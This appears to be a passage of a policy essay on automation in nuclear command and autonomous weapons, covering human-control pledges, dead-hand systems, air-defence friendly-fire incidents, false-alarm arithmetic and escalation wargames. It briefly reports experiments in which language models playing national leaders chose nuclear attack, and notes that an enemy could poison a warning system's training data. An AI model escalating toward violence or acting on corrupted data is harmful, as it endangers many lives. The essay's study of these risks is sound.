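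The Trump administration kept the American commitment but altered it slightly. Its 2026 report adds "in all cases" and drops "all actions critical to". One could read the new sentence as wider, because it is no longer limited to critical actions, or as looser, because a single person somewhere in the process might satisfy it, whereas the old sentence required one at every critical step. The association treats it as a reaffirmation, and nothing public suggests that the drafters meant more. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*, the Pentagon's policy chief has ruled out a new posture review, so a fuller official version may not appear soon.

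These are national declarations, which a later government can change. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a July speech by the association's director, gives an American example. In 2023, the State Department's first draft of a declaration on military AI included a request that all governments keep human control over nuclear decisions, but the published version left this out. The 2026 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for which the American and Russian reports were written, ended without an agreed outcome. The major nuclear powers have not agreed on what a human "in the loop" means and are not holding talks on how to put it into practice.

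### The vote on resolution 80/23

Mexico proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, and assured other delegations that the draft had no budgetary implications and set up no new process (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), goes further than any of the national statements. In it, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, although Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

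The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear power voted in favour.

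Their reasons had little to do with opposition to human control. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered for Britain and the United States, the three governments objected that the resolution did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, but repeated their commitment to human control in the same paragraph. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise the other positions. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the resolution covered only command systems and ignored differences in how states run them and how much they disclose.

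Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear powers also wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. That is plausible, because the resolution would have them explain publicly how they keep control, and they have always been secretive about such systems. The American vote also fitted a wider policy. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that, on a companion resolution about military AI in general, the US delegation warned of "a global governance regime" for the technology. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier.

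On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control of both early-warning and command systems, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting.

### The Senate committee's ban

The Senate committee's clause would turn part of the American policy into a legal prohibition. Members of both parties had sought one since 2023. The bill is not yet law, so the American exclusion still rests on policy statements, including the one in the defence act for 2025.

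A ban on using AI for the "decision" might not prevent a president from ordering in advance that a computer launch missiles if it detects a certain pattern of explosions. An administration could argue that the president made the decision and the computer only carried it out. The older phrase about "positive human actions in execution" protects better against this because it requires a person to act when the order is carried out as well as when it is given. The two clauses together would fairly clearly exclude such a system. The US and Chinese statement might not, if leaders can exercise "control" by setting the conditions beforehand.

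The committee also does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. Liang reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed such a ban in a separate bill. Her bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), also lists AI for selecting nuclear targets or carrying out a launch as a "high-consequence" use. Before the Pentagon could deploy anything on that list, a very senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had been through realistic testing and legal review. The official would also have to ensure there were fallback procedures for when the system degrades, behaves abnormally or comes under enemy influence.

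### Warnings, targets and advice

A person can make the final decision and still depend on machines for everything she knows about the attack. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. Petrov could doubt the system because he knew it was new and ground radar showed nothing. An officer who receives one high-confidence summary that merges satellite, radar and intelligence reports has less to check it against.

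Kimball expects "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgement, to be worst under stress. He also worries that software could give a president a short menu of nuclear and conventional responses during an attack, and that the president would then choose freely among options that no person had drawn up. Language models playing national leaders have chosen to use nuclear weapons in experiments, which gives some reason for concern about such menus. Planners also choose targets years before any crisis, and none of the statements above clearly covers AI that helps them do so.

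The phrase "informing and executing" covers some of these uses and is the best part of the American, British and French commitment. But a human "in the loop" for warning could be an officer who passes on the computer's assessment. Mennesson and Harjani add that few real nuclear crises are available for training or testing such a system, so good performance in simulations may not carry over to a real crisis. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat.

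The United States already uses AI close to these functions. Kimball quotes the commander of its nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission of analysing large streams of data. This does not mean AI has a role in launching anything, but a promise that covered only the launch decision would leave out most of what the command does with AI.

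Kimball's proposals are more specific than the official texts. He wants AI that helps with early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and he would forbid AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans, whether in peacetime or after nuclear weapons have been used. He calls such barriers "firebreaks". Physical disconnection would prevent a software error in the warning system from reaching launch authority, but a false warning could still lead a person to order a launch.

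In February 2026, a group of former ministers, generals and diplomats made a more modest proposal. They asked each nuclear state to review its own safeguards against false warnings and unauthorised launches, according to the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026). Such reviews are easier to start because they need no treaty or inspection, but this also makes them harder for others to check.

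### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

An autonomous weapon with an ordinary warhead can also make nuclear war more likely by attacking the other side's nuclear forces. The promises about nuclear decisions do not cover such a weapon. The doctrine Russia published in November 2024 allows a nuclear response to an attack on state or military sites if losing them would disrupt Russia's nuclear retaliation. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones reportedly hit a Russian radar that detects incoming missiles. The drones in Operation Spider's Web attacked bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons, and some of the drones flew on by themselves after losing their signal.

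Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack, so its threshold is evidently higher than a literal reading of the doctrine suggests. But people in Kyiv had chosen those targets and could weigh the risk. China keeps both attack submarines and submarines carrying nuclear missiles at a base on Hainan, and an uncrewed submarine hunter ordered to sink any submarine that leaves the base might not tell them apart. Kimball points out that the mere presence of such hunters could make a government doubt that its missiles would survive, giving it a reason to use them early in a crisis or to build more.

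Nuclear forces, their radars and their communications should be on the list of targets that only the highest authority can approve, and a weapon that is out of contact should have no permission to attack them. This rule would be easy to apply to a radar at a known position but harder to apply at sea, where the safest course may be to keep out-of-contact weapons away from the waters that missile submarines use.

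### When nobody can reach the leaders

If the patrol boat's gun locks when its link fails, an enemy can disarm the boat by jamming the link. Nuclear planners faced the same problem on a much larger scale. If nobody may launch without an order from the national leader, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing the leader or cutting communications. Three governments prepared for this in different ways.

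The Soviet answer was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. The best-known account is David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which relies partly on people who worked on the system, so this is reported practice rather than a published rule. It worked roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as shaking, light and radiation.
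3. The system checked whether the links to the military leadership were still working.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles that had survived.

According to Hoffman, the designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but the Soviet leadership did not adopt it. Perimeter's defenders thought that it made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning, since retaliation would follow even if he died. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, so Perimeter could calm Soviet leaders but could hardly deter anyone else. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said in an interview that Perimeter still existed and was on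 duty.

Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that in the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave certain senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to consult him or if nobody could reach him. His successors kept such arrangements for years. By 1968 the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, even if the attack had been conventional or accidental. President Johnson's advisers noticed the flaw, and he approved changes that October. The orders had contained this plainly unwanted response to a foreseeable case even though experts had written and reviewed them.

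Each new British prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The sealed letters stay in a safe aboard, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. The options are reportedly to retaliate, hold back, use the commander's own judgement, or put the submarine under an ally's command. Crews can act on the letters because they do not need a code from ashore to launch.

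Leaders in all three countries chose a fallback beforehand, as a commander must for the patrol boat, but they left people to carry it out. A submarine commander who opens the letter can still take days to consider whether the silence has some other cause. That puts him in a better position than the patrol boat's gun or a president who has only minutes.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

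Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed automating more of this process. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (War on the Rocks, August 2019), they argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons, including hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, could leave a president too little time to learn of an attack, choose a response and order it. They suggested an AI system with predetermined responses that would detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct American forces faster than people could.

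The argument resembles the one for automatic guns on ships, but it is weaker for nuclear weapons. A gun that fires at a false target usually wastes some bullets, and its designers have tested it against thousands of real flying objects. A nuclear system would have no real attacks to learn from, and its first mistake could kill millions of people. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, but a system meant to save minutes would have to act on warnings, and Petrov's satellites gave a convincing false one.

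Critics replied quickly. Luke O'Brien wrote in the same outlet that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that no one supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused.

Lowther and McGiffin were right that a president might have only a few minutes to respond to missiles fired from nearby. But the United States keeps missile submarines at sea that an enemy would struggle to find, and their crews can retaliate hours or days later. Better communications with those submarines, and better arrangements for who takes over if the president dies, would meet most of the need without automating the decision to retaliate. The United States has since said it will keep a human in the loop for executing the president's decisions, which rules out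 what Lowther and McGiffin proposed.

### Poseidon

Russia has built a weapon, Poseidon, that overcomes the first barrier. It is an uncrewed torpedo about 20 metres long, powered by a nuclear reactor and armed with a nuclear warhead. President Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 as a weapon of intercontinental range that could strike coastal targets. In October 2025 he announced that a submarine had launched one and that it had run on its reactor for the first time. Estimates of the warhead's yield range from about two to 100 megatons.

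Radio waves hardly penetrate deep water, so Russia's Poseidon torpedo presumably has to steer itself for most of its journey. Russia has not said whether anyone could stop it on the way. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. A torpedo travelling 10,000 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour would take just over four days, long enough for two governments to agree a ceasefire while it was still on its way.

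None of the promises about the decision to use nuclear weapons would prohibit this. If the Russian president orders the launch, a human has made the decision, which satisfies the requirement that human judgement play a "decisive role". New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026, and Russia had maintained that it did not cover Poseidon. A rule that covered the weapon would have to apply after launch, for instance by requiring the torpedo to disarm itself unless it receives a fresh order before the end of its run. Military planners would object that an enemy could then stop it by blocking the signal. They raise the same objection to locking the gun on a patrol boat.

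## Whether a machine can tell that it is under attack

Any rule that lets the patrol boat shoot back if attacked depends on the boat's ability to recognise an attack. The best evidence comes from Patriot, Phalanx and similar weapons, because official inquiries have examined several of their mistakes in detail. These weapons mostly have to identify missiles, which is easier than judging the intent of a small craft.

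### The Tornado over Kuwait

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the jet began its descent, their screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. The system sent the coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

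The crew had obeyed the rules of engagement on self-defence, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry. The inquiry faulted those rules and the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. Programmers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. Instructors had also taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

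The Tornado did not answer the query because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that with a better picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. After losing its link, the patrol boat would be in much the same position, but without a crew who might suspect a mistake.

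American investigators found no negligence either, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Since nobody had broken the rules, a machine that followed them would also have fired, probably sooner.

### The F/A-18 near Karbala

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. There are two accounts of how this happened.

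*Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an army psychologist who led the service's later work on Patriot crews, describes a false alarm. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit a jet.

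The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's official summary, which differs from Hawley's account. In the summary, one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then made it too. Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. The summary did not explain how a jet came to look like a faster missile. Hawley's account explains more, but it is one specialist's reconstruction. In both versions, a safeguard that commanders were relying on failed to stop a false alarm. In Hawley's it was the standby setting, and in Central Command's it was the second opinion.

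An army briefing written after these cases recommended operating Patriot manually and said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). "Autonomous" probably means a battery working apart from its headquarters, as in the British inquiry. The Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the new rule was never tested.

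Crews still mistake friendly aircraft for attackers. One night in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s from its own carrier group within about a minute, hitting the first and narrowly missing the second. The navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the ship had mistaken a friendly contact for an incoming anti-ship missile, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The group had reached the Red Sea only a week earlier, and Houthi forces in Yemen had just fired drones and missiles at it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

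### The Jarrett and the decoys

On 25 February 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles from the battleship USS Missouri, off Kuwait, with its Phalanx gun set to fire automatically. The Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metal strips that reflect radar and draw missiles away. The Jarrett's gun fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the Missouri. One went through a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

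The Pentagon's account, in GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, calls this a malfunction and places it during a real attack, in which a British destroyer shot down an Iraqi missile. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it that afternoon, during a false alarm. Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, a British ship's crew mistook the smoke for a missile launch, and the Missouri launched chaff in response. If TWZ is right, a gun on another ship then misidentified the chaff as a target.

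Neither account gives the time available, but it was probably only seconds. Phalanx checks a target's speed, and chaff mostly drifts, so a fault in the gun seems likely. The Missouri's flares and chaff had also worked as intended that day, confusing the real missile's guidance, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*.

### The Stark and the cost of restraint

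After these cases it is tempting to keep automatic weapons switched off. The crew of the frigate USS Stark had done so in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987, when an Iraqi fighter flew south over the water. The Department of the Navy (2018) has released the formal investigation with its opinions blacked out, but the findings of fact are mostly readable:

- **20:15.** The captain hears about the fighter and tells the officer in charge of the ship's defence to watch it closely.
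- **21:01.** The Stark's own radar picks it up.
- **21:03.** The fighter is 43 nautical miles away. An operator asks to send the standard warning, and the officer tells him to wait.
- **21:05.** The fighter turns towards the ship at about 32 miles. Nobody notices.
- **21:07.** The pilot launches an Exocet missile. A lookout reports a bright light on the horizon, and the officer sees that the fighter has turned.
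- **21:08.** The crew radio two warnings, and a sailor goes up to arm the decoy launchers. The pilot launches a second missile.
- **21:09.** The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later.

Thirty-seven sailors died. The crew fired no weapon and launched no decoy. The Phalanx gun was on standby throughout, and its operator had left for the toilet at 20:50. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters he normally kept the gun out of automatic mode because it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He also said his crew were switching it to automatic when the missile struck, but the investigation contradicts this.

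The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that the investigating admiral concluded the ship's weapons, properly used, could have defended it "without requiring the ship to absorb the first hit". Automatic mode might not have been enough, because the gun had intermittently failed one of its tests, the crew had not fired it since March, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire. But leaving the gun on standby, a caution much like the one that would have saved the Tornado's crew, gave it no chance of defending the ship, and 37 people died.

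The officer had some grounds for his assumption. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in nine months and struck 40 ships, none of them American warships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. But the ship's briefings had warned that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger, and he could have sent the warning at 21:03 at no risk to anyone.

Fixing one kind of error can also produce the other. In July 1988 the crew of the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. When the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), he listed "the STARK tragedy" as part of the background to the shootdown.

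In a third incident, between those two, a missile came near two American warships in the Gulf nine months after the attack on the Stark. Their captains were close to firing, with the Phalanx set to fire by itself if the missile approached, but they held back. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship* reports that an officer with the convoy said firing "would have been correct" but that the captains were not wrong to hold back. The rules allowed either choice, which would be awkward for a programmer, whose software has to make one of them when given the same readings.

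### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare compared with harmless contacts, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in Iraq in 2003, or more than 4,000 flights for each engagement.

Given nine missiles and 41,000 flights, a detector that recognised every missile but mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile would raise nine true alarms and 41 false ones. Some 82 per cent of its alarms would be false, although it would be right about 99.9 per cent of flights. Patriot did much better, making two fatal mistakes, or about one for every 20,000 flights. The board also judged that eight of its nine engagements with missiles succeeded and that the ninth probably did. But by Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements as a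 missile defence were of friendly aircraft. Because some 60 Patriot units were watching the same sky, the board put the number of times one of them could have observed a friendly aircraft in the millions, enough for even a tiny error rate to cause deaths.

The general rule is a formula for the chance that an alarm is real. If *r* is the share of contacts that are attackers, *h* the share of attackers the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless contacts it wrongly flags, then

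chance that an alarm is real = *hr* / (*hr* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

In an example with invented figures, the patrol boat meets 5,000 small craft in a season and one of them attacks. Its detector catches 95 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other craft. Over the season it raises about 50 false alarms and, nearly always, one true one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is a little under 2 per cent.

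An independent second check of the same quality helps a good deal. Only about one harmless craft in 10,000 would set off both alarms, so the chance that a double alarm is real rises to about 64 per cent. But requiring both alarms means the boat misses nearly 10 per cent of attackers instead of 5. These figures also hold only if the checks are independent. Two cameras looking through the same haze are not, and if Central Command's summary is right, neither were the posts that agreed about the F/A-18.

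The first figure, the share of contacts that are attackers, matters most, and no sensor on the boat can measure it. In the middle of a raid, when one craft in ten is hostile, a single alarm from the same detector is correct about 91 per cent of the time. A commander who learns from intelligence reports that a raid is likely can adjust the settings, but a boat without a communications link has to rely on the figure loaded before it sailed. It could revert to a cautious setting when that figure gets old, much as an automatic gun's firing zones could expire, but an enemy could wait for the change.

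### Weighing the two errors

How strong the evidence of an attack must be before the boat acts on it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare engineering course (2004) estimate that failing to launch a Patriot missile might lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If the death tolls are 1,000 and ten, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 1 per cent. This helps to explain why crews trusted the automatic mode, although the estimate of thousands of deaths is based on the incoming missile hitting a crowd.

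For the patrol boat, the result of the same sum depends heavily on what the boat is protecting. Suppose there are 30 people on the supply ship and four in each approaching craft. If firing would certainly save the ship and holding fire would certainly lose it, the break-even probability of an attack is four divided by 34, or about 12 per cent. If the boat is alone, no lives are at stake on its own side, so the sum never comes out in favour of firing on people. No lawful rule of engagement would let a crew sink a boat on a 12 per cent suspicion, and the sum leaves out any war that a wrong shot might start. But it shows that a single threshold for "under attack" would be wrong for most of the boat's work.

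When the target is a missile, a false alarm usually wastes only ammunition. Machines are also good at predicting whether a missile will land harmlessly. Patriot crews did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because the system predicted that they would, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

### Deliberate deception

The arithmetic covers only accidental errors, but an enemy can also cause errors deliberately and choose when they happen. Decoys are the oldest way to do this. Russia has sent large numbers of cheap foam drones with its attack drones to use up Ukrainian ammunition. A gun that fires at a decoy has correctly detected an approaching object, but it still uses up ammunition as the enemy intended.

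False position signals can make a harmless vessel look hostile, or a hostile one look harmless. In June 2021 public ship-tracking data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate heading for the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both moored in Odesa. Interference can also mislead a boat about its own position. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, and the maritime analysis company Windward blamed interference with its satellite navigation. A patrol boat that strayed into foreign waters this way might mistake a coastguard cutter coming to challenge it for an attacker.

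An attacker can also pose as someone else. On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz to give Hitler a pretext for invading Poland. Uncrewed craft make such deception easier, because there is no crew to capture and anyone can paint a flag on a hull. A provocateur who knew an autonomous boat's settings could fly a fast drone at it from behind a neutral ferry, so that the boat fired towards the ferry. Checking what lies behind the target would defeat this version, but only if the designers had thought to include that check.

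### Jamming, intrusion and who is behind them

The boat can identify jamming with more confidence than it can identify an attack. It can often distinguish jamming from a loose aerial, because jamming raises the background noise in its receiver and a loose aerial lowers it. It cannot easily tell whether the jamming is aimed at it, because the transmitter may belong to a friendly ship protecting itself or to a coastal state interfering with every receiver in the region. Direction-finding can locate the transmitter, which may be on a fishing boat, but cannot show who paid for it.

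The same event can also have opposite explanations. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland. The Polish government called it deliberate, while Belarus said that jamming had thrown drones off course. Governments could argue about this for several days, but a weapon on the border would have had minutes to decide.

An intrusion is harder still to judge, because a competent intruder leaves few signs and may plant false ones. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained clues pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of them used by the Ukrainian military. To a machine relying on one of these modems, the attack would have looked like an ordinary lost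 link. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia on 10 May, almost eleven weeks later. Some of that delay was diplomatic, but a fallback rule would have to take effect within a small fraction of that time.

Seeing the weapons does not settle who is responsible either. After drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi oil plants in September 2019, the Houthis claimed the attack and the United States blamed Iran, which denied it. Even a hit on the machine itself is poor evidence that an enemy fired. Besides the two aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003, the Defense Science Board describes an incident in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one. If the battery had automatically shot back, it would have fired at an American pilot.

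## Whether automatic return fire spreads a conflict

If an automatic weapon fires by mistake on another state's forces, those forces may have automatic weapons that fire back. No single command could then stop the shooting and investigate, as one can when a Patriot battery fires on a friendly pilot.

Suppose the two small craft approaching the supply ship are uncrewed, and their navy has also programmed them to return fire. The patrol boat mistakes a searchlight for a muzzle flash and fires a burst. Both craft shoot back. A missile battery ashore that shares their data launches at the patrol boat, and an American destroyer over the horizon, which has orders to protect the ship, launches at the battery. Each machine has followed its rules, and a lawyer could defend most of the steps individually. If each response takes 20 seconds, the destroyer launches at the shore battery about a minute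 after the first burst, before the admirals on either side know who fired first.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked at the Pentagon and now helps run the think tank CNAS, calls the spread of a conflict through automatic return fire a "flash war", after stock-market flash crashes. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped to push the Dow Jones index down by about 9 per cent, and most of the loss reversed within the hour. The fall in the main futures contract stopped after the exchange's computers paused trading in it for five seconds. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators have since installed circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, but that battlefields have none. He later told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that nobody has a good answer to how leaders would end a war fought at superhuman speed.

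How far such an exchange spreads depends on how many engagements each engagement sets off. Suppose that whenever side A fires, side B's machines respond on average *a* times, and whenever B fires, A's machines respond *b* times. A full round trip then multiplies the shooting by *ab*. If *ab* is below 1 the exchange dies out, and one mistaken shot by A leads on average to

(1 + *a*) / (1 − *ab*)

engagements in total. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.2, that makes ten. If both are 1.5, each round trip more than doubles the shooting, which goes on until somebody intervenes or the weapons run out.

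The figures are invented, but the formula implies that A can stop the exchange without B's agreement, though A then has to withstand B's replies. If A's boats never return fire automatically, *b* is zero, and the mistake results in four engagements no matter how aggressive B's machines are. Shooting down an incoming missile draws almost no reply, but firing at the launcher is much more likely to draw one.

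The comparison with markets also exaggerates the speed. A computer can place thousands of orders in a second, but a missile may take a minute to arrive, and a small boat carries only a few. A fight between a handful of boats would probably end quickly. The danger is that it may leave sailors dead and two governments each believing the other fired first. Cyber weapons have fewer physical limits, and an automated cyber exchange that spread to nuclear command computers could look like preparation for a first strike. Either kind of exchange, even if very short, could start a longer war between people.

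No such exchange between two states' automatic weapons is publicly known. The evidence comes from incidents in which people kept control and from games.

### When the loss is only a machine

The main counterargument is that losing a machine makes it easier for leaders not to retaliate. The standard example is the Global Hawk that Iran shot down on 20 June 2019. President Trump said he had stopped the retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, after hearing that about 150 people might die, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. He had already told reporters that a person aboard would have made a big difference. An Iranian commander said his forces had deliberately spared a crewed American aircraft flying nearby. The World (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a broader war.

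One case can't prove that, since Trump may have been looking for a reason not to fight. But events six months later support the same conclusion. On 27 December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed, then killed Soleimani, and Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops. Tension had been building for months, so the contractor's death was not the only difference between the two cases.

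In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) put national security professionals through crisis scenarios in which the other side had shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and checked the results with a survey experiment. He concluded that drones help limit escalation once a crisis has begun. He examined practical reasons for this as well as emotional ones, such as anger over a death. Players in a wargame don't face grieving families or a hostile press, so the game may understate how strongly a real government would react to losing a crew.

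In each of these cases a person weighed the loss against the possible responses, and automatic return fire would remove that step. If the Global Hawk had been armed and fired at the battery that hit it, it might have killed the battery's crew before anyone in Washington knew about the attack. Trump would then have been deciding what to do about Iranian deaths and a probable Iranian response, not about a lost aircraft. The argument from cheap machines therefore supports holding fire more than returning it.

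An incident can grow when one side goes after the launch site, as happened between Israel and Syria in 2018. On 10 February an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had crossed from Syria. Israeli jets then bombed the drone's control vehicle inside Syria, Syrian air defences brought down one of the jets, and Israel attacked about a dozen more sites. The incident grew from a lost drone to a large air raid within hours, even though people made every decision.

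Lin-Greenberg also argues that drones make governments use force more often, because losing one matters less. He calls this a moral hazard, according to Vercesi's *The Remote Revolution* (2026), a report on a talk he gave that February. Space Daily quotes him as saying that people expected drones to be a "slippery slope", but that in many cases the escalation has not followed. The two effects change the risk of war in opposite directions. If drones made armed incidents five times as common and each incident a fifth as likely to grow into a war, the overall risk would be unchanged. Nobody has measured either number well enough to say which effect is larger.

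The 2026 war with Iran is a poor test of the argument that automatic return fire spreads a conflict, because both governments were already fighting when the Corsairs went into Bandar Abbas. The Lightfish's encounter with a Chinese destroyer that June came closer to the conditions needed to test it, but the destroyer did not fire.

### Wargames with autonomous forces

RAND, an American research institute, came closest to testing Scharre's worry directly, in a wargame it described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The systems' speed led to unintended escalation. Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve, which seems particularly dangerous because a commander who switches her boats to automatic as a warning also removes the person who could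 hold them back if the other side misreads the warning.

RAND's researchers thought that machines would probably understand signals less well than people, especially signals of de-escalation. An uncrewed patrol boat can detect that a craft has turned away, but it may not understand that the other side is offering to de-escalate when it stops shooting. The researchers also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits Lin-Greenberg's results, since an attacker risks more by killing a crew. They called the work exploratory, and one game can show that machine speed may cause escalation but not how often it would.

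A later experiment, reported in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, was more reassuring. It was a randomised trial of crisis simulations, run in early 2023, that varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and players mostly combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. Uncertainty about the rival's algorithms increased escalation only once fighting had begun, but that is mostly when automatic return fire matters, so the finding does little to answer Scharre. Another RAND study, for the US Air Force, concluded that a single technology is rarely the main cause when deterrence fails and that the risk is greatest when several technologies combine. Fast weapons, jammed links and false position data could easily coincide in a crowded strait.

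### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also had language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, play the leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three opening situations (calm, an invasion and a cyberattack).

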